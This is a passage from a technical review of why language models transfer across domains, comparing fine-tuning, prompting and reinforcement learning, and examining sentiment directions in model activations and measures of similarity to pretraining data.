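The pattern has exceptions. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with text from web searches, most prompted models had no advantage, although GPT-J and the largest OPT model did. On a newer set of Wikipedia questions, every model scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so fine-tuning on Wikipedia text apparently does not reduce accuracy when the test also uses Wikipedia text.

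Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, object that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned for only two to five epochs (passes through the training data), which may be too few for a fair comparison. The objection is reasonable, but short training probably does not explain the trend. Awadalla and colleagues trained some models for 10 or 15 epochs, using methods that update only a small number of parameters, and these models were neither more nor less robust than the rest.

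When fine-tuned on few examples, models that wrote out their answers as text kept some of the robustness of zero-shot use, while models given a new output head did not.

### How a new head can distort features

A new head usually starts with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can damage transfer. It compares fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only the head.

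Their theory uses a simplified model, $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ comes from pretraining and turns an input $x$ into features, and the head $v$ turns the features into a prediction. For one training example with correct answer $y$ and squared error, the gradient with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B\,(v^\top B x - y)^2 = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\,v\,x^\top.$$

Because of the factor $x^\top$, fine-tuning changes $B$ only along the directions of the training inputs. If $u$ is orthogonal to all of them, then $x^\top u = 0$ and its features $Bu$ do not change. Fine-tuning thus changes the features of inputs like the training data but not those of very different inputs, while fitting a single head to the changed features.

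A two-dimensional example shows the result. Suppose the correct answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pretraining has found the single feature $x_1 + x_2$, so the ideal head is 2. Every training example lies along the first axis, such as $x = (1, 0)$ with answer 2.

1. Linear probing leaves the feature alone and learns the head 2. The model is then right on every input, including those unlike the training data.
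2. Fine-tuning with a head that starts at 0 increases the head and the feature's weight on $x_1$ together, until their product is 2. With very small steps, the head ends at about 1.25 and the weight at about 1.60. The weight on $x_2$ is still 1.
3. The fine-tuned model therefore computes $1.25\,(1.60\,x_1 + x_2)$, or $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$. It makes no errors on the training data, but for the input $(0, 1)$ it predicts 1.25 instead of 2.

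Training the head first prevents this. The head is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so the error and the gradient are zero and the weights don't change. Real features are never perfect, so some error remains and fine-tuning still adjusts them, but there is much less error to correct.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with good enough pretrained features, the out-of-distribution error of fine-tuning stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early cannot eliminate it. The bound grows with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$, which measures how badly the initial head $v_0$ matches the ideal head $v_\star$.

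They then tested the three methods on ten shifts between image datasets. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Method | In-distribution, average | Out-of-distribution, average | Sketches to other kinds of picture | CIFAR-10 to a close copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

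Fine-tuning did much worse than linear probing when the test images looked very different from the training images, and better when they were nearly the same kind. Fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1% even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy on the shifted data, which a developer would not normally have. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning did better out of distribution on one dataset of animals, by 71% to 66%. Changing the features does less harm when they are poor to begin with.

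Direct measurements of the features only partly support the theory. Fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The simplified model predicts a much larger difference, with no movement for inputs at right angles to the training data. When the head was trained before fine-tuning, both distances fell to about 0.001, as expected from the theory.

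These experiments all use images. The question-answering results fit the theory in that adding a new head did more harm than having the model write out the answer. It is less obvious why methods that update only a few parameters did not help there. Perhaps a small number of new parameters can still change the features a great deal.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Another remedy fine-tunes the model as usual and then moves it part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, take the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ and average them one by one:

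$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* recommends $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. The fine-tuned network started from the pretrained one, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two separately trained networks normally gives a useless one, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

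The evidence again comes from vision. Wortsman and colleagues mainly used CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on images with captions, which can classify a picture without labelled examples by comparing it with phrases like "a photo of a lemon". Averaging raised accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, the averaged model was 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned one, and it lost at most 0.3 points on the reference data.

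Their results also show that distorted features cannot explain all of the accuracy lost under distribution shift. Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and averaged 73.3% on the five shifted versions. With a new final layer trained on ImageNet and everything else frozen, it scored 85.4% on ImageNet but averaged 71.8% on the shifted versions. The features had not changed, so the drop must come from how the new layer used them. Presumably it gave weight to features that help on ImageNet photographs but mislead on sketches or sculptures.

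### Recent comparisons on text classification

In 2022, prompted models were more robust than fine-tuned models but scored lower on SQuAD. On simpler tasks, the gap in scores has since become small. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, a 2026 study of language models and smaller classifiers, compares zero-shot systems with models fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test data. The three best zero-shot systems scored about one point lower on average, although the differences on individual datasets were often large, in both directions.

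Prompting seems to work especially well for sentiment classification. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), some zero-shot models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, but most did worse than fine-tuned models on genre and topic. Genre and topic label sets have their own guidelines, which models learn better from labelled examples than from label names.

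*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers, concludes that zero-shot use is preferable to fine-tuning when the only labelled examples come from another domain. But fine-tuning can help a model handle different prompt wordings. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), small models' accuracy on IMDb reviews depended on the prompt's wording, but after fine-tuning with one wording, they did equally well with the others. The test varied only the instructions, so it provides little evidence about transfer to new kinds of text.

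### Invented facts and artificial languages

Ordinary datasets may contain material that was also in a model's pretraining data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, avoided this problem by inventing facts or using fictional ones. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on these facts or put them in its prompt, then asked questions that required inference.

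One dataset describes fictional celebrities, for example by naming a person and then the film she directed. The test gives the description and asks for the name. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it was nearly always wrong, because it tended to answer with names it had been trained to predict, whatever the question, which resembles relying on a spurious feature.

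The contrast was weaker in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues also built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with nonsense words, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. In-context learning was moderately better than fine-tuning at reversing relations and combining facts, but hardly better on categories for which the articles gave only one fact. Reversals sometimes worked with fine-tuning alone, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer.

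The researchers repaired much of fine-tuning's weakness by prompting a model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training facts, and adding these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as in-context learning, and in many cases better. So changing the weights does not in itself prevent flexible use of new information, but the training text may have to spell out consequences that a model can work out when the facts are in its prompt. On some tests, a smaller Gemini model did worse in context than after ordinary fine-tuning, so the advantage of prompting depends on the model.

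Ghosh and colleagues used meaningless strings of symbols to teach artificial grammars to 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, either by fine-tuning or by examples in the prompt. A model counted as having learned a grammar if it gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. Fine-tuning usually worked better on the original grammar. On versions with one to five changed rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both did well only on the version closest to the original.

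If prompting transfers better because it leaves pretrained knowledge intact, its advantage should disappear on tasks where pretraining supplied little knowledge. The result on artificial grammars is consistent with this. However, Ghosh and colleagues also found that fine-tuning transferred better than in-context learning on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset where pretrained knowledge should matter. They suspect contamination and an unclear boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the question-answering trend holds for every task.

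### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the model learns from its own attempts instead of from supplied answers. The model generates several answers, a program checks them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the changed rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised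 per-step accuracy in the test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

A fall this steep probably reflects the form of the answers more than a loss of spatial reasoning. A model trained to answer "north" may keep doing so when only "left" and "right" are accepted. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a similar failure in Llama-3.1-8B. After training on a single task, all three recipes that included fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a wider set of tasks, while the three that used only reinforcement learning raised it. The fine-tuned models lost points because they produced gibberish, which scored zero.

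Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a more general explanation. They measured how far training moves a model's answers on the new task away from those it would originally have given:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\Bigr],$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ the trained model's. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Training that shifts them to 0.99 and 0.01 gives $D \approx 0.14$, while training that shifts them to 0.01 and 0.99 gives $D \approx 3.8$. Both models are always right, but the second has moved much further. Reinforcement learning tends to choose the nearer solution because it strengthens answers that the model already gives. Fine-tuning goes wherever the supplied answers lead.

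In a small image experiment, $D$ accounted for 96% of the variation in how much a network forgot of an earlier task, and in language models it accounted for 71%. For the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels lay closest to the original network's answers. Fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning has a special ability to generalise, although forgetting old tasks is different from failing on a new kind of text.

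Later work supports this. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, while fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem gave a lower average. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, and fine-tuning on the same number of attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones, did equally well. Fine-tuning did better still when 90% of the attempts came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B. This shows that the data matter more than the training method, but reinforcement learning is still needed to train the model that produces most of those data.

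Some of these averages also depend on the format of the answers. After fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B's solutions alone, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. This is far below chance, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

The length of training also affects transfer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one epoch, the model had gained little on other subjects and got worse at following instructions. After eight epochs, it had improved on both, rising from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. Training on poor solutions had the opposite effect, lowering the programming score to 20.4%. SQuAD teaches a model to pick out short answers, whereas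 worked solutions can teach habits, such as checking a step, that are useful in other subjects. This difference may explain why more SQuAD examples reduce effective robustness while longer training on worked solutions improved transfer.

### What the results imply about pretraining

GPT-J and OPT could already answer questions about many kinds of text before fine-tuning on SQuAD. Training the head first, averaging the weights and choosing training answers close to the model's own all work by keeping the adapted model near the pretrained one, which helps only if the pretrained model already contains something that transfers. The mathematics results show that fine-tuning can add to this, but it seems to build on what is already there. After training on the same worked solutions, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gained 17.6 points on programming, while the 8-billion-parameter version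 gained only 1.9.

Pretraining therefore looks like the main source of transfer, but these experiments do not show which property of pretraining is responsible. Kumar and colleagues' theory assumes features that work both in and out of distribution. They suggest that such features could come from pretraining on inputs of both kinds, which is the coverage explanation. Greater scale might produce the same features without such inputs, and a model that is well calibrated in many domains might also have them. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires experiments that vary the pretraining and keep the adaptation method fixed.

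## How next-word prediction yields sentiment features that transfer

Pretraining gives a model no sentiment labels, so its ability to classify sentiment needs an explanation. The usual one is that the words people write next depend on the opinion they have just expressed. To predict those words well, a model has to represent the opinion in some form, and a classifier can use that representation.

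### The label as the next word

Suppose a pretrained model is given the text "The food was cold and the waiter rude. Overall it was" and assigns the next word a probability of 0.050 for "terrible" and 0.002 for "great" (the numbers are invented). The rest of the probability goes to words like "a" and "not". "Terrible" has 96% of the two adjectives' combined probability (0.050/0.052), so comparing them labels the review negative. After a review that praises the food and the waiter, the two probabilities might be reversed.

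This lowers the cross-entropy loss, so training pushes a model towards it. If half of all reviews are favourable, a model that ignored everything before "Overall it was" could do no better than give each adjective the average probability, 0.026. The two words would then add 0.190 to the expected loss at that position, compared with 0.162 for a model that takes the opinion into account. The reduction is small, but the opinion also affects how likely "recommend", "refund" and "again" are, so similar reductions occur throughout the review. They also occur in other kinds of text, since people call phones, films and train journeys great or terrible. One internal feature for sentiment would lower the loss on all these kinds of text.

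In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) tested how well next-word probabilities alone can classify sentiment. They ran the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on film-review sentences from SST and fitted linear classifiers to its outputs using 6,920 labelled sentences. The next word after a review usually starts another sentence, as "The" does, so they also tried adding the prompt "This movie is". The table gives accuracies in per cent.

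| What the classifier uses | Review alone | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of ":)" and ":(" | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| Probabilities of at most 30 chosen tokens, such as "boring" and "charming" | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| 768 random combinations of all word probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 |
| The model's 768 internal features | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 91.4 | 92.3 |

A classifier can judge a review's sentiment fairly well from the probabilities a language model assigns to just two emoticons. With so few inputs, training on labelled sentences can do little more than set the weight of each probability, so the model must have learned most of what it needs to judge the review during pretraining. In zero-shot use, no labels are available to set those weights, and a model's general preference for one label word can distort the comparison.

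### A bound on the classification loss

Saunshi and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Let $p^*(w \mid s)$ be the true probability that word $w$ follows text $s$, and let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a positive text and $-1$ for a negative one. A linear classifier gives each word a weight $v(w)$, computes the score $\sum_w v(w)\,p^*(w \mid s)$ and predicts the label from the score's sign. Its error can be measured by the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y \cdot \text{score})$, which is zero only if the score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

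In the restaurant example, weights of $+1$ for "great" and $-1$ for "terrible" give a score of $-0.048$. The sign is right, but the loss is still 0.952. Weights of $\pm 21$ bring the score to about $-1.01$ and the loss to zero. The weights have to be larger when the words that indicate sentiment are rarer.

A task is $(\tau, B)$-natural if some classifier with all its weights between $-B$ and $B$ has an average loss of at most $\tau$ when it uses the true probabilities:

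$$\min_{|v(w)| \le B}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y \textstyle\sum_w v(w)\,p^*(w \mid s)\bigr)\Bigr] \le \tau.$$

Saunshi and colleagues argue informally that, for a task that can be framed as sentence completion, $\tau$ is at most four times the error rate of the best possible classifier, and $B$ is 1 divided by the total probability of the words that indicate the label.

Now suppose that a language model's cross-entropy loss on its pretraining distribution $p_L$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value. For a $(\tau, B)$-natural task whose texts come from a distribution $p_T$, there is a linear classifier on the model's own word probabilities whose average loss satisfies

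$$\ell_T \;\le\; \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

The coverage coefficient $\gamma$ is the largest number such that $p_L(s) \ge \gamma\, p_T(s)$ for every text $s$. If 1% of the pretraining text has exactly the same distribution as the task's texts, $\gamma$ is at least 0.01. It equals 1 only if the two distributions are identical.

The proof has three steps:

1. The hinge loss never changes by more than the score does. Using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones therefore adds at most the root-mean-square error of the score on the task's texts.
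2. Because $p_L(s) \ge \gamma\, p_T(s)$, the mean squared error on the task's texts is at most $1/\gamma$ times the mean squared error over all pretraining text.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result on the distance between two probability distributions, limits the squared error on each text to $2B^2$ times the excess cross-entropy there. Over all pretraining text, that excess averages at most $\varepsilon$.

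To see what the bound is worth, suppose the telling words have a total probability of 0.2, so that $B = 5$, and the best possible classifier makes 2% errors, so that $\tau = 0.08$. The bound then takes these values:

| Excess loss $\varepsilon$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.32 | 7.15 | 22.44 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 2.32 |
| 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

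A classifier with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1, so any bound of 1 or more is vacuous. The bound is vacuous whenever $\varepsilon \ge \gamma(1-\tau)^2/(2B^2)$. The error rate never exceeds the hinge loss, so a bound of 0.30 guarantees an error rate of at most 30%.

An excess loss of 0.1 means that the model gives the actual next word, on geometric average, a probability about 10% below the ideal one. Such a model would be very good, but the bound would still be vacuous even if the pretraining data consisted entirely of reviews. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the shortfall would have to be under 0.02% for the bound to be informative. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real text, so $\varepsilon$ is unknown. The theorem is best read as an account of which quantities matter, not as a guarantee about any existing model.

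The coefficient $\gamma$ gives an especially pessimistic bound. If even one task text is ten thousand times rarer in pretraining than in the task, $\gamma$ falls to 0.0001. If a task text could never occur in pretraining, no positive $\gamma$ exists and there is no bound. Adding a prompt lowers $\gamma$ further, because few web texts end in "This movie is", but it also helps by making words that reveal sentiment more likely. Researchers who study coverage in practice use less strict measures of similarity between bodies of text.

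The pessimism comes from assuming that all of the model's errors could fall on the task's texts. If reviews are 0.1% of the pretraining text, the excess loss on them could be $1000\,\varepsilon$, with none anywhere else. Saunshi and colleagues therefore also prove a version with a refined coefficient that depends on where the errors actually fall. With $\Delta_s$ for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones after text $s$, it is

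$$\tilde\gamma = \min_v \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_L}\bigl[(v^\top \Delta_s)^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_T}\bigl[(v^\top \Delta_s)^2\bigr]}.$$

If the errors are similar on all kinds of text, $\tilde\gamma$ is close to 1 however rare reviews are. So a model could do well on text that its pretraining data hardly contained, if what it learned from other text made its predictions equally good there. But even with $\tilde\gamma = 1$, the bound in the example is vacuous at an excess loss of 0.1.

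The theorem covers one task at a time, so it guarantees a good classifier for reviews and another for tweets, but not that a classifier fitted to reviews works on tweets. But the proof applies to any fixed set of weights. If "great" and "terrible" indicate the same thing after a tweet as after a review, the same weights have a bound in both domains, with a separate $\gamma$ for each. Fitting a classifier only to reviews may still produce different weights that work only on reviews.

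GPT-2 computes its word probabilities from 768 features, so it cannot represent every possible distribution. Saunshi and colleagues prove a similar bound for 768 particular combinations of the probabilities, with $\varepsilon$ measured against the best model that has the same word vectors. On SST without a prompt, those combinations gave 83.3% accuracy, while the features themselves, which people use in practice, gave 87.5%. The theory does not fully explain this difference.

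### A sentiment unit

Three years earlier, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a sentiment feature inside a model that predicts text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without using the star ratings as labels. When they fitted a linear classifier to the units, they found that one unit carried most of the information about sentiment.

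On IMDb film reviews, a threshold on that unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, while a classifier on all 4,096 units gave 92.88%. Using all the units also gave 91.8% on SST, above the previous best of 90.2%. Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at a high or low value while the model wrote new reviews, and the reviews were favourable or unfavourable accordingly. This shows the unit influences what the model writes. They did not remove the unit, so the experiment does not show how much the model's predictions depend on it.

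The model transferred less well to text that was less like product reviews. On Yelp, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used short word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model had never learned about hospitality or atmosphere, which matter in reviews of businesses but not of products. It also did poorly at judging whether pairs of image captions like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" have similar meanings. Even IMDb may not have been very different from its training data, since Amazon customers also review films.

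"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" interprets its results in a way close to the coverage explanation. The paper argues that it is unrealistic to expect a model trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a product review, and it recommends pretraining on more varied text.

### Sentiment as a direction

At each layer, a Transformer represents each token as a vector of activations. A concept can correspond to a direction in that vector space, spread over many units, and seldom corresponds to a single unit. The simplest way to find a sentiment direction is to subtract the average activation vector for negative examples from the average for positive ones.

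In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared five methods of finding a sentiment direction in GPT-2, using sentences built from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". The cosine similarity between the resulting directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Their similarity to random directions was at most 0.02.

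The direction reflects the context of words as well as their dictionary meaning. In the phrase "You never fail", the word "fail" is negative in the early layers and becomes positive in later ones, after the model has combined it with "never".

To test whether a model uses the direction, researchers can remove it. If $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ a vector of activations, they replace $h$ with

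$$h' = h - (h^\top u)\,u,$$

which sets the component along $u$ to zero and leaves the rest alone. Tigges and colleagues applied this to Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on SST reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Since chance is 50%, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed the result by less than 1%.

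Removing the direction only at commas lowered the score by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model apparently gathers the sentiment of the preceding words there and uses it later.

Tigges and colleagues also tested the template-trained direction on natural reviews. They took pairs of SST phrases with opposite labels and swapped only the component along the direction, in one layer of Pythia-1.4b. With the best method, this reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The effect is considerable for a direction learned from artificial sentences, but the simpler methods achieved only 12% to 17%. Much of the sentiment in real reviews must therefore lie elsewhere, or take a form that a change in one layer does not reach. Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found one universal direction or only the main component shared by several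 more specific ones.

Newer models differ widely in how much they rely on such a direction. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, obtained one without positive or negative labels, from about 450 short passages written to evoke anger, joy and seven other emotional states. It was the direction along which the model's average activations for the nine states differed most. Removing it lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B, which left Qwen3-8B at chance. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points on average. Llama still scored 82%, so it must have other ways of representing sentiment.

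Random directions may be too easy a comparison, though. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions from two Qwen2.5 models and found that this changed the activations far more than removing a random space of the same dimension. On tweets, removing the whole emotion space lowered scores by over nine points in both models. When they scaled the removal down to match the change from removing a random space, the drop beyond that from random removal was 2.4 points in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points in the 3-billion one. On SST-2, this extra drop was about 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

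This does not refute the earlier results, because most of the sentiment information was still there. Going by the sizes that Khan and colleagues report, the scaled-down version removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. But the finding means that comparisons with random directions, as in the studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Radwan, probably overstate how special the sentiment direction is.

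### Across domains and languages

A sentiment feature transfers if the same direction works in different kinds of text. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o describe 221 invented events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they subtracted the activations for the bad version from those for the good one. The average difference for a tone or audience on new events had a median cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with the direction from the training events.

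For single pairs, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference between good and bad versions. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. The two findings are compatible because averaging cancels much of what is particular to each event. They also suggest how a model can contain a sentiment direction that transfers and still yield a classifier that does not transfer. A classifier trained only on formal text could also use the part of the difference specific to formal text, which would be a spurious feature elsewhere.

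Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, computed a sentiment direction from each of three text collections: Facebook posts; a mixture of letters, blogs, news and other prose; and literary texts that included nineteenth-century Danish hymns. They then used each direction to score sentences in all three collections. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.66 to 0.70 when the direction came from the same collection and 0.64 to 0.67 when it came from another. Changing the domain lowered the correlation by at most 0.04. Their model was trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, not to predict the next word, so the result may not carry over to models like GPT-2.

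They also found that neutral sentences lie off to one side rather than midway between negative and positive ones, which gives the data a curved shape. A single direction may therefore work poorly for identifying the neutral class, which is part of what makes the tweets in BOSS difficult.

Khan and colleagues offer some evidence from next-word predictors. They trained small classifiers on SST-2 sentences or on tweets and applied them unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews, with no neutral class. Classifiers that used only the difference between the log-probabilities of "positive" and "negative" scored between 92% and 96%. Adding the eight emotion directions changed the scores by between −0.3 and +1.6 points. The difference between two words' log-probabilities was therefore enough for good transfer, as the completion view would predict. However, the Amazon reviews are public, and Qwen2.5's pretraining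 data may include them.

Results across languages are less consistent. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* shows, in a single example, that a direction learned from English adjectives picks out positive and negative words in the French opening of a Harry Potter novel. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.47 between the English and Spanish directions and 0.16 between the English and French ones. Qwen3-4B performed at chance when the direction came from stories in Japanese, Arabic and Russian, but a smaller multilingual model did better than the English baseline.

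*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) added a direction derived from English sentiment words to a model's activations while the model continued neutral sentences in 11 languages. A continuation counted as a success if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the right language. For Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the success rate was 95.0% in English, 90.7% in German, 54.6% in Hausa and 25.6% in Sundanese. A direction built from all 11 languages raised the rate for Basque from 54.7% to 60.7%, but the rate for Sundanese only to 27.2%.

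The decline roughly follows how much text exists in each language, as the coverage explanation predicts. But a model that writes poor Sundanese would fail this test even if its sentiment direction were perfect, and the automatic judge, GPT-4.1, may also be less reliable in Sundanese.

### From an available feature to transfer

A sentiment feature makes transfer possible only if the classifier uses it. The T5 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews classified only half of the BOSS tweets correctly, although pretraining may well have given it such a feature. Wortsman and colleagues found with frozen image features that a new final layer can lose robustness just by giving weight to the wrong features.

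The completion view may also help explain why sentiment transfers better than other tasks. ELECTRA-large did far worse on new data when the task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. People often follow a complaint with a word like "terrible", but they seldom comment on their own grammar, so training a model to predict the next word is less likely to produce an easily usable representation of grammaticality. This explanation applies to ELECTRA and BERT only by analogy, because the theorem covers models that predict the next word, and BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

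None of this favours any one of the three explanations. In the bound, more text like the test material raises $\gamma$, while a larger model or more training can lower $\varepsilon$. If better prediction on one kind of text also improves prediction on others, the refined coefficient can be high without much coverage. Calibration is also related to $\varepsilon$. A model with $\varepsilon = 0$ would give the true probabilities, so it would be calibrated within every domain that pretraining covers. If $\varepsilon$ is small but positive, the model can still be badly calibrated in a rare domain, because its excess loss there can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma$.

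## How far similarity to the pretraining data explains performance

Testing the coverage explanation requires measuring how similar the pretraining data are to a task. The coverage coefficient in Saunshi and colleagues' bound is too strict for this, so researchers use looser measures, which differ in what must match between the data and the task.

Suppose a model has to label tweets as positive or negative. Its pretraining data might use the same words about as often, in any kind of writing; contain the same kind of document, such as other tweets; or contain the same task, in texts that pair an opinion with a verdict, such as reviews with star ratings. A corpus can match in one of these ways and not another. For example, film reviews with ratings contain the task but no tweets, and tweets of football scores contain little of the task.

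### Matching words

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measure how well the words match with unigram cross-entropy, which uses only word frequencies. Let $Q(w)$ be the share of a benchmark's text made up of the word $w$, and $P(w)$ the word's share of the pretraining corpus. Then

$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w) = \underbrace{-\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 Q(w)}_{\text{entropy of } Q} + \underbrace{\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}}_{\text{divergence of } Q \text{ from } P}.$$

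The entropy depends only on the benchmark. The divergence is zero if the corpus uses the words in exactly the benchmark's proportions, and it grows as the proportions differ. For example, suppose there are only three words:

| Word | Benchmark | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "dull" | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "price" | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

For corpus A, the unigram cross-entropy is 0.5 × 1.32 + 0.25 × 2.32 + 0.25 × 1.32 = 1.57 bits. For corpus B, it is 0.5 × 3.32 + 0.25 × 3.32 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 2.57 bits. The benchmark's entropy is 1.5 bits, so the divergence is 0.07 bits for A and 1.07 bits for B. The one-bit difference means the benchmark's words are, on geometric average, half as frequent in B as in A.

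Only comparisons between corpora on the same benchmark are meaningful, because the entropy alone varies by 1.86 bits across the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used, far more than the difference between any two of their corpora.

They trained models from scratch with 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters, using the same procedure for every corpus. The four corpora were FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), DCLM (another filtered web collection), C4 (an older one) and OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit). OpenWebText was large enough only for the smallest models. They tested the models on ten zero-shot benchmarks of science questions, everyday reasoning and similar tasks. On most of these, the evaluation program picks the candidate answer to which the model gives the highest probability.

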